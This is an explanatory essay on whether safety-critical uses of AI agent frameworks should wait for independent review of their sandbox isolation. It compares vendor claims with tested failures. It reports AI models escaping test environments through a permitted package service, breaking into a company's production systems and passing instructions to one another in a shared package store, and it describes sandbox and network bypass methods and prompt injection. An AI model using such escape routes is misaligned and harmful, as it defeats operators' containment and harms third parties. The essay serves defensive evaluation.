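# Whether safety-critical uses of AI agent frameworks should wait for an independent review of their isolation

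## Agent frameworks, their releases and the decision to deploy

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, code execution and memory, and runs its multi-step work. The model produces text, some of which the framework turns into actions. *AgentWall* (2026), a paper that proposes a safety layer for agents on local machines, says that frameworks provide planning, tool use, memory, and the splitting and ordering of tasks, and that most are built more for capability than for enforcing limits while the agent runs. Some vendors now ship limits too, typically as a sandbox, which is an environment meant to restrict what the code and tools an agent runs can read, change or contact.

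A vendor can make a new claim about isolation with any release. For many users, a wrong claim would mean leaked data or a lost day's work. In a safety-critical deployment, it could lead to injuries or interrupt a service on which lives depend. Should a team running such a deployment hold back a new version until independent reviewers have tested the claim? Independent reviewers are people who neither built the product nor depend on its passing.

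### From the model's output to an effect elsewhere

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a programming agent that has to add a feature to a large code repository, run the tests and open a pull request (a request that the project's maintainers accept the change). The steps are roughly as follows.

The framework sends the model the request and a list of tools with the arguments each one takes. The model returns text that names a tool, such as the one that runs shell commands, and contains a command. This text has no effect outside the model until the framework acts on it. The framework parses the text, perhaps checks it against a list of permissions or asks a person to approve it, and runs the command. It then sends the command's output, such as a list of failing tests, back to the model as text, and the loop repeats. After some rounds, the model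 returns text that names the tool for pull requests. The framework then contacts the code-hosting service with the team's credentials and makes a change on a system that somebody else runs.

Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, gives the example of a model with access to a tool that switches on a light bulb, so that a typed request results in a physical change. The model only produces text and the tool acts on it, which is why vendors mostly put the tools in the sandbox and leave the model outside. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) locates the danger at the step from decision to action, where a system may treat the model's output as ready to execute without enough checking.

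*Sandbox Agents*, OpenAI's documentation for the sandbox in its Agents SDK (a framework for Python and TypeScript), distinguishes the "harness" from "compute". The harness is the part around the model that runs the loop, routes tool calls, handles approvals and keeps the logs. Compute is where commands run and files change, and the sandbox normally encloses only this part. The harness can also run inside the sandbox, but OpenAI describes this as a convenience for prototypes, since it puts both parts within the same boundary.

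In the programming task, the tests ran inside the sandbox, but the pull request may well have gone out from the harness, where even a flawless sandbox would not have affected it. The phrase "sandboxed agent" is misleading because it suggests that the whole agent runs inside the sandbox. Jing and colleagues count five boundaries at which isolation can fail: between the agent and its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents, and the outside environment. A code sandbox mainly covers the execution of actions.

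An agent's effects on other systems can be hard to undo. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not reverse it. Whether a sandbox would have helped depends on how the agent reached the waiting list.

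### What a sandbox consists of

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes the most common way to isolate an agent, which is to start a fresh container from a known image, run the agent's code in it, and destroy the container at the end. How much protection this provides depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, through which every program accesses files, memory and the network.

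A container is a group of processes with its own restricted view of files and network, running on the same kernel as everything else on the machine. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for securing agents on server clusters, points out that one kernel flaw can therefore be enough for code to escape the container.

A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that sits between a container and the real kernel and handles the container's requests. gVisor, an open-source example, gives each sandbox its own user-space kernel. This exposes less of the real kernel to attack but slows down programs that make many such requests.

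A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the code its own complete kernel on virtual hardware, so a flaw in that kernel is not enough by itself to expose the host. The overhead is low. *Firecracker*, the paper on the microVM that Amazon has used for its Lambda service since 2018, reports less than 5 MB of extra memory per container and a startup time under 125 milliseconds with a minimal kernel.

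The same line in a release note can describe different kinds of isolation. With OpenAI's SDK, the developer chooses where the sandbox runs (a temporary workspace on a local machine, a Docker container or a hosted service) and sets this for each run, not in the agent's definition. Two teams on the same version can therefore have quite different isolation, and "version 4 isolates execution" may be true for one and false for the other.

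Even the strongest isolation protects against only some risks. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that an attacker does not need to break out of a container if they can reach an exploitable service over the network, and that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture." *AgentWall* adds that containers and virtual machines restrict the environment but, by design, do not check whether a particular command or network destination makes sense for the user's task.

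### Hostile text and catalogued flaws

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. It works because a model receives both instructions and data as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six agencies from five countries, describes an agent that monitors email. An attacker puts instructions into a phishing message, and the agent downloads malware without a user having to click on anything. The hostile text can also arrive through a web search or through tool output that the framework feeds back to the model.

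When an agent reads material from outside, its sandbox may have to withstand code chosen by an adversary as well as the agent's own mistakes. A barrier that reliably stops accidents can still fail against someone who is looking for a gap in it.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security property. Publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of a year and a serial number, so that patch notes, scanners and news reports can refer to the same flaw. The catalogue is useful for judging old versions but nearly useless for a new one, because a flaw gets a number only after somebody has found and reported it. A version released last week will therefore tend to have a clean record whatever its quality.

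### Who decides on a version, and what they have in hand

Engineers usually propose an upgrade because they want new functions and bug fixes, and a security team judges what the upgrade exposes. Where failures can hurt people, the owner of the safety case should also have a say. A safety case is the documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its owner answers for that argument when part of the system changes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber security agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, covers AI in industrial plant. It recommends that senior leadership, technical experts from both the plant and IT, and the cybersecurity team take part in governing the AI, and that humans remain responsible for physical safety.

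A framework upgrade may never reach these people because it looks like routine maintenance to a software team. The version number in a configuration file goes up, the tests pass, and the change is released with many others. If the new version also moves a security boundary, someone has to notice that before these people hear about it.

Without an independent review, those deciding whether to deploy a framework have to rely on release notes, documentation and the vendor's own statement. OpenAI's April 2026 release, which added sandboxed execution to the Agents SDK, shows how much they can learn from these sources. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, that separating harness and compute "helps keep credentials out of environments where model-generated code executes." The trade publication Help Net Security left out "helps" in *OpenAI updates Agents SDK,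 adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026), reporting that the separation keeps credentials out of those environments. In its documentation, however, OpenAI acknowledges that the sandbox may run code "with narrow credentials and mounts", since an agent may need them to install packages or reach storage, and advises developers on how to limit them.

A team that read only the news story would conclude that no credentials ever reach the generated code. According to the documentation, some may, depending partly on the team's own settings, and the feature is in beta, so its defaults may change. OpenAI's documentation is fairly candid, but neither it nor the news story describes anyone trying and failing to get out of the sandbox. The six agencies advise restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions "regularly verified as secure", which requires someone to verify them.

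### An invented example: the electricity distributor

The following case is invented. An electricity distributor, the company that runs the local lines and substations between the transmission grid and the customers, uses an agent in its operations department. When a storm sets off several hundred alarms in a few minutes, the agent writes and runs short programs to work out which fault came first and which alarms followed from it. It then drafts switching orders, which list the breakers to open and close in sequence, for example to cut power to a line before a repair crew touches it. A control engineer reads each draft and decides whether to issue it.

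The agent runs on a host with a network path to the control room, which someone opened so that alarms would arrive promptly. The framework's vendor now promises "isolated execution" in a new release, which nobody outside the vendor has tested.

Harm could come by two routes. A tired engineer could issue a draft that is wrong, and a crew could then work on a live line or a hospital lose its supply. Or generated code could reach the control-room systems directly over the network path, with no engineer in between. The vendor's promise applies only to the second route, and it is unclear what it covers. It might cover the host's files but not the network, in which case the warning from gVisor's developers applies in full. Prompt injection is a risk as well as bugs, since alarm records often include free text from field crews, contractors and equipment suppliers, and the distributor does not control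 everyone who can write there.

The distributor is in this position against official advice. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in this kind of plant, and they prefer designs that send data out of the control network without leaving a permanent way in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The distributor can fairly reply that drafting is not making a safety decision, but this does not address the objection about the network path. Still, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also observe that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, so it is plausible that a team would face this choice.

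### The case for waiting

The argument that the distributor should hold the new version back until an independent review has tested it needs four premises:

1. An untested claim is a weak guide to how the software behaves.
2. Independent review finds enough of the gaps between claim and behaviour.
3. The result of the review still applies to what the team deploys.
4. Waiting costs less than the harm it prevents, and no cheaper measure does as well.

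The first premise supports testing but doesn't establish who should do it. The distributor's own engineers could test the sandbox on a spare machine. The premise also requires a claim precise enough to fail a test. "Isolated execution" is not yet that precise, because it doesn't name a version, a configuration or the things that code inside the sandbox cannot reach.

The second premise depends on the review being independent, and it contains a vague word, "enough". A review that reliably finds crude gaps but misses subtle ones would help a lot against an agent's accidents and less against a determined attacker. How much a review finds also depends on the reviewers' time, access and skill, which independence doesn't guarantee.

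The third premise concerns whether the review is timely and matches the deployed system. Suppose the reviewers test version 4.0 with microVMs, and the distributor runs 4.2 with containers because its older servers support nothing else. The review may be excellent, but it covers a different system from the one the distributor runs. A fast release schedule makes this worse, because the tested version falls further behind the current release while the distributor waits for the result.

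The fourth premise contains two comparisons, and waiting could be the worse option for the distributor in either. While it waits, the distributor stays on the old version, which may have known flaws that the new one repairs. If the old version runs generated code with no isolation, even a leaky barrier is probably better, and waiting for a proven one prolongs the greater risk. The second comparison is with cheaper measures. One is outer containment, isolation that the deploying team puts around the whole framework and that does not rely on the framework's own controls. The distributor could, for example, replace the network path with a one-way feed of alarms, and much less would then depend on whether the vendor's claim is true. Another is a cooldown, a fixed waiting period between release and adoption with no review, which leaves other users to find the flaws. The distributor could also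 adopt the new version in part, by giving it less authority or using it away from the control room.

Refuting any one of the four premises defeats the argument, but doing so does not always favour adoption. If the old version is too dangerous to keep running during the wait, the distributor has a reason to upgrade now. If reviews miss most of the serious gaps, or are out of date before anyone can use them, no available test can justify relying on the sandbox, and the distributor has a reason to take the agent off that host, whichever version it runs.

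## What an isolation guarantee promises

An isolation guarantee is a claim that, in a stated version and configuration, activity inside a boundary cannot reach stated things outside it. "Isolated execution" falls well short of that. A tester would need to know six things:

1. which activity the boundary confines
2. which things outside it the boundary protects
3. whom the boundary has to withstand
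4. which mechanism enforces it
5. which configuration the claim assumes
6. which version of the software the claim describes

An isolation guarantee may cover less than a buyer would guess. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, some automatic scripts and locally configured tools often run outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit their settings can therefore influence what happens outside it. NVIDIA's security testers recommend blocking all writes to configuration files, wherever they are, and putting the whole programming environment inside the sandbox. A vendor could truthfully write that generated code runs in a sandbox and still leave these scripts, tools and settings outside it.

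The adversary may be the agent itself. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a post from the security firm Trail of Bits about GPT 5.6-Cyber. The model escaped from virtual machines often enough to convince the post's author that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills, since even a harmless feature such as a display adds something to attack. A stripped-down microVM exposes less, so this conclusion may not apply to it. Some projects name their adversary. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains which threats the setup addresses and which it deliberately does not. It also helps readers work out which of four layers (a clean environment, a file sandbox, tool permissions and forced confirmation) enforces a given restriction.

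Isolation mechanisms and their configuration can vary even within one vendor's range. Willison (2026), a programmer who has tried many sandboxes, summarises Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). The Claude.ai website uses gVisor, the Cowork product runs a full virtual machine, and Claude Code on a local machine uses one mechanism on macOS and another on Linux. A claim about "Claude's sandbox" would have to name the product and, for Claude Code, the operating system. Docker's *What is Sandbox Security?* warns that the default settings for isolation on a shared kernel are permissive. *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* treats the lifecycle as part of the sandbox, including what survives from one run to the next. If files survive, a file planted in one run is still there in the next.

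### The distributor's release note, filled in

The hypothetical electricity distributor has a release note that promises "isolated execution". The table compares that phrase with a claim that a tester could try to refute.

| Part | What the vendor supplied | A claim that could fail a test |
|---|---|---|
| Confined activity | "Execution", which may or may not include tools | Every program the model writes, and every process those programs start |
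| Protected things | Blank | Host files outside one working folder, and every machine on the control-room network |
| Adversary | Blank | Someone who can write text into alarm records and so get code of their choosing to run |
| Mechanism | Blank | A microVM with no network device |
| Configuration | Blank | MicroVM mode switched on, a fresh machine for each run, alarms copied in as a file |
| Version | The new release | 4.0 |

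The vendor specified the version and about half of the confined activity. The distributor cannot use the right-hand column to fill in the rest until the vendor accepts it or a test confirms it. The distributor can email the column to the vendor and ask which lines are true, which may settle the matter early. If the vendor answers that microVM mode needs newer servers than the distributor has, the claim may be true but useless in this control room.

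### Approval, stop buttons, training and logs

Isolation is protecting the control-room network if the network would stay out of reach even when the model returned the most harmful command it could and nobody was watching. This test separates isolation from the other safeguards around an agent.

An approval prompt fails this test because it needs somebody to be watching. NVIDIA describes manual approval as the most common way to manage the risk from hostile text, but warns that people get used to the prompts and start approving actions without reading them. Some products let software decide instead. Claude Code has an "auto mode" that decides which commands may run, and Willison relays a claim by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that one attack got past it 80% of the time. In both cases, the forbidden action can still happen if the person or program misjudges it.

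A stop button works only once someone or something presses it, so it limits how long the harm lasts. Logs don't block anything, but a team may learn from them that a boundary has failed.

Training changes how likely the model is to return the harmful command. Anthropic divides the risk of its deployments into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It writes that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Isolation limits that damage. Jing and colleagues see research moving towards boundaries that the system's structure enforces and that do not depend on instructions in a prompt.

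Isolation is not always the most important safeguard. The distributor still depends on the control engineer to guard against a wrong switching order.

### A scale for comparing sandboxes

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project that appeared in March 2026, tries to make sandboxes comparable by scoring them on seven layers. From the bottom up, these are:

1. compute isolation, which separates the agent's execution from the host
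2. resource limits on processor time, memory and disk
3. the filesystem boundary
4. the network boundary
5. credential management, or whether the agent can see and send out secrets
6. action governance, or whether it can carry out destructive operations
7. observability and audit, or whether people can see what it did

The list covers more than isolation, since its top layer is mostly logging. A product could score well on that layer and still let the agent reach everything.

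Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes the mechanisms behind the scale. It is an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, which sells environments for running agents.

| Strength | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is no control | A sandbox without a memory limit |
| 1 | The program inside can ignore the control | A setting that asks programs to send their traffic through a proxy |
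| 2 | Software enforces the control, and only an operator can change it | A filtering proxy that provides the only way out |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the control, and nothing can lift it once it applies | Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts a process's access to files |
| 4 | The protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox | A virtual machine with no network device |

Protection for secrets can reach the top level too. Willison describes a hosted sandbox from the software company Deno in which the code receives only a placeholder for each password or key. A proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real secret when the code contacts an approved address, so the code never holds the secret itself.

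A second digit, from 0 to 3, records how fine the control is, from a simple on-off switch to separate rules for each resource. E2B, a hosted sandbox built on Firecracker microVMs, scores 4.1 for compute isolation but only 1.1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secrets it receives. The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if the filesystem, network and credential layers all reach strength 2. E2B falls short on credentials, and its high compute score does not make up for that. The taxonomy's author considers a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials to be the most common setup, and says it gives a false sense of security.

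Since no product covers all seven layers well, the taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. The combined score is probably optimistic, because the higher score is right only if everything the agent does passes through the product that earned it. A tool that filters the agent's requests, for example, may miss traffic from a program the agent has started.

The bigger weakness is that the project's makers inferred nearly every score from documentation without testing the products, according to the chief executive of Coder, who likes the project. Version 1.0 covers 26 products and is still awaiting community review. The project labels the unverified scores and supplies a probe that users can run against a real sandbox. Until more people have run it, a high score mainly shows that the vendor claims a strong mechanism, and some products have behaved differently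 from their documentation.

The scale also doesn't account for the adversary. Its seven threats are kinds of damage, such as data theft or destructive operations, and a microVM gets a 4 regardless of who is inside it. "The attack surface doesn't exist" is a fair description of a missing network device, but it fits a virtual machine less well because the software that provides the virtual hardware can still be attacked, as the Trail of Bits result suggests.

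### When the boundary permits a service with wider reach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested on their hacking skills had left a restricted environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for information about the test. They got out through a service that supplied software packages, the only outside connection the environment permitted.

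Whether the boundary held depends on what the rule was. If the rule was "agents may connect only to the package service", the agents may have followed it the whole time, because the service made the onward connections. If the rule was "nothing the agents do may reach the internet", the boundary failed completely. Both rules describe the same network setup, and an engineer could easily write the narrower one while meaning the broader one.

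An isolation guarantee has to cover everything the confined activity can reach, including through permitted services. For the distributor, "the sandbox can contact only the alarm server" would be a poor guarantee if the alarm server can send commands to substations. The guarantee has to name the substations as protected, and a tester then has to examine the alarm server as well as the sandbox.

The same incident contains a clearer case of a boundary that held as promised. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out sandboxes, left an access point open to anyone on the internet, and the escaped agents used it to run code. Willison quotes Modal's chief technology officer, who told Reuters that this had not compromised the company's platform or isolation in any way. He may well be right, because Modal promises to keep its customers' code contained, and it can do that even when a customer lets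 strangers run code in the sandbox.

Permission to reach a service also doesn't settle what an agent may do there. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) discusses an agent at a gym whose permissions covered which booking function it could call but not whose reservation it could change. CoSAI treats this as an authorization problem and wants each permission to name the person the agent acts for, the action, the resource and the conditions. A six-part guarantee can express some of this by listing other people's reservations as protected. But a code sandbox could not enforce that protection, because a permitted and a forbidden change may look identical at the network boundary, so the booking system would have to check whose reservation is being changed.

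### Would a better sandbox have been enough?

The chief executive of Coder argues that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He considers the talk of AI breaking out a distraction, because poorly built sandboxes are easy to leave and this one, he says, lacked ordinary precautions such as access controls and separated privileges. His argument rests largely on the network boundary, where a single proxy gives a weaker guarantee than a barrier below the application level.

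He has products to sell, and his evidence is thin by his own account. When he tried to score OpenAI's environment from public information, he could give the network about a 2 and credentials a 0 or 1. He found only the phrase "highly isolated" on compute isolation and nothing on files or resource limits. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens finds the public accounts of the July breaches plausible but hard to verify, and he sees why OpenAI might not want to publish a detailed description of its sandbox.

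Still, several people with no stake in Coder agree with much of the diagnosis. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes an openly available model from 2025 could have managed this kind of escape, and that people are surprised only because they assume OpenAI's sandboxes are better than they are. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta and has since co-founded a security company, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew this could happen and did not take basic measures to prevent it. According to Saxe, models had already escaped their environment twice inside OpenAI, and the company thought it had fixed the problem.

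In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, presents himself mostly as a referee of other people's arguments. Part of his account supports the view that OpenAI was careless. He reports that a team there saw an agent posting on an improvised message board in late May and did nothing, and that after a crash in July the company rebuilt the affected machine without repairing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

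But Green also describes a problem that stronger isolation of each agent would not have prevented. Agents in separate sandboxes found that they could leave instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green asks readers to replace the package store with email, Slack or shared documents, and the test agents with personal assistants that different people run independently. Those conditions could allow a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. It could spread even if each assistant's sandbox worked as described, because an assistant that handles email has to be able to read and send it.

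Ordinary precautions would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but they will probably not be enough for every useful agent. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, takes roughly this position, arguing that known methods would have stopped this incident but that securing agents is an unsolved problem that will need investment as they improve. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, about a popular personal agent, explains that more access makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous, and that a sandbox only lets the agent's owner choose the balance between the two.

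Cutting the connection is the simplest way to deal with a permitted service that reaches too far. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports on an open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that asks organisations to keep models that can carry out cyberattacks off the internet as the initial default. For models that stay connected, the signatories regard the range of permitted actions as critical. The distributor could come close to disconnection by copying alarms in as a file, but the file would still contain the alarms' free text. If a contractor's own agent writes some of that text, one agent's output becomes another agent's input even though both sandboxes are intact.

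### What a mathematical proof adds

If a tester tries ten thousand forbidden actions and the framework refuses them all, the result covers only those ten thousand actions. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) set out to write a proof that covers every action a model could return. They worked on PocketFlow, a deliberately small agent framework, and checked the proof with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

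The first step was to specify what PocketFlow may do. It may read files only inside a set workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. Formally, this policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) that is true if the event *e* is allowed. Here *s* is the state of the framework before a step, *a* is the action the model returns, *e* is the event at the boundary (such as a file read), and *s*′ is the state afterwards. When the framework rejects an action, it produces an event with no outside effect.

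In the proof, a function with no content stands in for the language model. Dafny knows only that the function returns some value of the type "action" and has to assume that it could be any of them. The main result is that, for every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on,

Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds at every step *i*.

Moon and Varshney use two descriptions of the framework, an abstract one simple enough that it can be shown to be safe and a detailed one closer to the working program. They show that the two start in matching states, that the abstract version can match every step of the detailed version with the same action, and that the detailed step obeys the policy if the abstract one does. By induction, the two stay matched for as long as the agent runs, and the detailed version never breaks the policy.

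For actions that go through the interface, this guarantee holds regardless of how the model was trained, how capable it is or who wrote the text it has just read. A request to read a file outside the workspace fails whether it comes from a confused model or a skilled attacker. By contrast, Moon and Varshney classify the guarantee from ordinary sandboxing as empirical, meaning that it rests on a finite number of tests.

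The proof depends on several assumptions. The most important, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, is that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the interface they modelled. If the agent can reach the network some other way, or exploit a flaw in Python or the kernel, the theorem does not apply. Users also have to trust both Dafny and the small piece of code that turns the model's output into actions, and that the program they run matches the detailed description. When Moon and Varshney ran the finished program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events, but this was an ordinary test rather than a proof.

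The policy can also be wrong, and a proof checker will not detect the error. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal specifications, using a template for the safety rules. One of their example workflows took actions that did not match any field in the template. When the language model had access to the workflow's code, it left the template's field empty, which made the safety rule trivially true because it had nothing to apply to. The specification still passed all three of their quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

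A proof that the framework enforces its policy would not necessarily have contained the agents in the Hugging Face case either. If the approved list includes a package service that can reach the internet, the framework can enforce its policy at every step and the agents can still get out through that service, so someone still has to check what each permitted tool can do.

PocketFlow's interface has only four kinds of action, and larger frameworks would need more proof. A harder limit, which Moon and Varshney acknowledge, is that if an interface offers a general command to run code, the guarantee is only as good as whatever contains that command. The distributor's agent works by writing and running programs. A proof could establish that the framework hands those programs only to the approved sandbox. Whether they can then reach the control room would still depend on the sandbox, which Moon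 and Varshney's proof does not cover.

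## Vendor claims compared with tested behaviour

Most teams will only ever have a vendor's description of the framework they run, rather than a proof like Moon and Varshney's. The first premise of the case for waiting is that an untested description is a weak guide to what the software does. Since 2025, outsiders have tested a number of these descriptions, and several vendors have confirmed the gaps those tests found.

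### Stop controls in six frameworks

The most systematic test, *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), examined three controls that frameworks offer to people supervising an agent: a pause for approval, a way to cancel a run, and a time limit. The results show how far a control's behaviour can differ from what its name and documentation lead people to expect. They don't show whether any sandbox works, because none of these controls confines code.

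Khan, an independent researcher in London, reads four promises into the controls:

1. While a run waits for a person's approval, the actions that the approval should hold back do not happen.
2. An action that the person rejects never happens.
3. A run that resumes after a pause does not repeat an action it has already taken.
4. Once the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout, the run has no further effects.

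He calls these promises implied because no vendor formally specified them, and he leaves the maintainers to decide whether a given gap is a bug or a design choice. His reading seems fair. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", and most people would take that to mean the whole run pauses.

Each test is a very small program that varies only the control. Khan defined a violation before running each test, so the result is either yes or no. The action is an entry in a log, which records when it happened and how often. The tests don't use a language model, because the controls belong to the framework and a model would only add randomness. Khan ran every test in at least three separate environments and got the same results each time.

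| Framework and version | Approval and rejection | Resuming | Cancelling | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Broken | Broken | Depends on the tool | Broken |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Broken | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (core 1.10.0) | Broken | Kept | Depends on the tool | Broken |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Broken | Kept | Depends on the tool | Kept |
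| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval before an action | No result | Broken | Reported only after the action has happened |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

In all five frameworks that can request approval before an action, another action in the same run went ahead while the framework waited for a decision, which broke the first promise. This also broke the second promise, because a reviewer cannot reject an action that has already happened. A faster reviewer would not have helped, since the action was complete before the framework could receive a decision. Khan leaves CrewAI out of this count because it requests human feedback only after a tool has run. LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five failures come from four independent designs.

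The other results are more mixed. Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action on resuming, but LangGraph's documentation warns of this, so it is hardly a false claim. Whether cancelling worked often depended on how the developer had written the tool, which the person cancelling would not normally know. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the usual way for the programming language. OpenAI's SDK does not allow its timeout to be attached to a kind of tool that it couldn't stop. This seems the best way to handle a guarantee that software can't meet, and it shows that the gaps are avoidable.

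Khan also ran the tests on Temporal, a system for long-running business processes that some teams use in place of an agent framework. An action went ahead during a pause there too. He does not count this as a broken promise, because Temporal's documentation does not imply that waiting in one part of a process stops the others.

### How often the approval failure would happen

The small programs show that the failure exists. Khan tested whether real models would cause it by connecting four of them to LangGraph and running each 300 times across three tasks. An action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%): 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. He chose these tasks because they tended to produce the failure, so the 18% rate is not an estimate for normal use.

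On tasks from τ-bench, an established benchmark that imitates customer service, models mostly took consequential actions one at a time and never made the kind of request that had caused the failures in the other experiment. GPT-4o sometimes requested two consequential actions together (in 9 of 52 cases), which is arguably worse. Khan concludes that the gap is mostly latent because of how current models tend to behave, which could change with a new model. Hostile text can also change this behaviour. When Khan planted an instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o produced the failure in 95 of 100 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

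Khan also searched public bug reports and found 13 incidents with the same kinds of cause. None describes an action that took place while someone was still deciding whether to allow it. He suggests that users may not notice when this happens or may blame the tool, which is plausible but also conveniently explains the lack of such reports. LangGraph's maintainers do treat part of the problem as real. One of them opened an issue about the missing barrier, and the project has merged a partial fix, but the issue is still open.

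Khan has his own interest, since he offers a repair called SoundGate, a separate program that holds every action until someone has decided on it. With SoundGate, no action ran early in any of the 1,200 runs. SoundGate works only if every action passes through it, and Moon and Varshney's proof relies on a similar assumption. Khan's interest is less of a concern for the failures he reports than for the repair, because he has made his test programs and their transcripts available so that others can rerun the tests.

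Whether the approval result matters to the electricity distributor depends on where its control engineer gives approval. If she reads a draft and then issues the switching order herself in another system, she doesn't rely on the framework's approval pause. If the distributor let the agent issue orders after a click in the framework, a crew's safety would depend on that pause, which failed in all five frameworks that have it.

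### Amazon's "complete isolation"

The clearest broken promise about isolation was a written one from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its hosted service Bedrock AgentCore lets agents run the code they write, and customers choose one of three network settings. AWS described one of these, sandbox mode, as providing "complete isolation with no external access."

BeyondTrust (2026), which sells software for controlling privileged access, ran code in this mode and watched from outside for any traffic. One routine kind of network request got out. The researchers used it to build a two-way connection through which an outsider could send commands and receive any data the agent's account could read. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately reported the same gap to AWS in November 2025.

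In September 2025, AWS reproduced the issue within three days of BeyondTrust's first report. It released a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it because of unspecified "other factors", and in December it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. AWS fixed the issue on 15 April, 226 days after the first report and 30 days after publication. Some press coverage predates the April fix and describes AWS as declining to make one.

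AWS said publicly that the service was working as expected, because sandbox mode has to reach Amazon's storage service and the requests in question support that access. It advised customers who want complete isolation to use a different setting, which takes more work to configure. The design is reasonable, but it doesn't match the original description, and AWS itself rated the problem 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

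The promise may also have made customers less careful. Unit 42 observes that people who trust the word "sandbox" often give the code inside it powerful permissions they would never give to code with open internet access. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every storage bucket and secret in the customer's account. A false claim of isolation can therefore do more harm than no claim, because a team that knows it has no network isolation will probably keep its secrets elsewhere.

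Neither group broke the isolation of the Firecracker microVMs in which AgentCore runs code, and BeyondTrust praises AWS for that isolation. If AWS had promised only that code could not escape the microVM, these tests would not have contradicted that promise.

### Four coding agents and the programs around them

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways past the boundaries of the coding agents Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The three researchers reproduced each finding over several months. They work for Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for this kind of problem.

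The claim tested is a rule of thumb about such sandboxes, not a quotation from any one vendor: the agent may change things inside the project folder, and the rest of the computer is safe. In almost every case, the agent obeyed the rule. It stayed inside the sandbox and wrote a file that it had permission to write, but a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded that file.

Cohen and colleagues sort the causes into four groups. Some sandboxes block a list of dangerous operations and allow everything else, so a single omission leaves a gap. Project settings can act as instructions for other programs. Lists of safe commands may allow a command by name, regardless of what a particular use of it does. Finally, a privileged background program may carry out actions for the agent that the agent isn't allowed to perform itself.

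| Product | Findings | Vendor's response, as Pillar reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 3 | Fixed all three; two have published advisories |
| Codex | 1 | Fixed it and paid a reward for a high-severity flaw |
| Antigravity | 2 | Accepted both as valid but lowered their rating as difficult to exploit |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI together | 1 | Fixed, with one published advisory |

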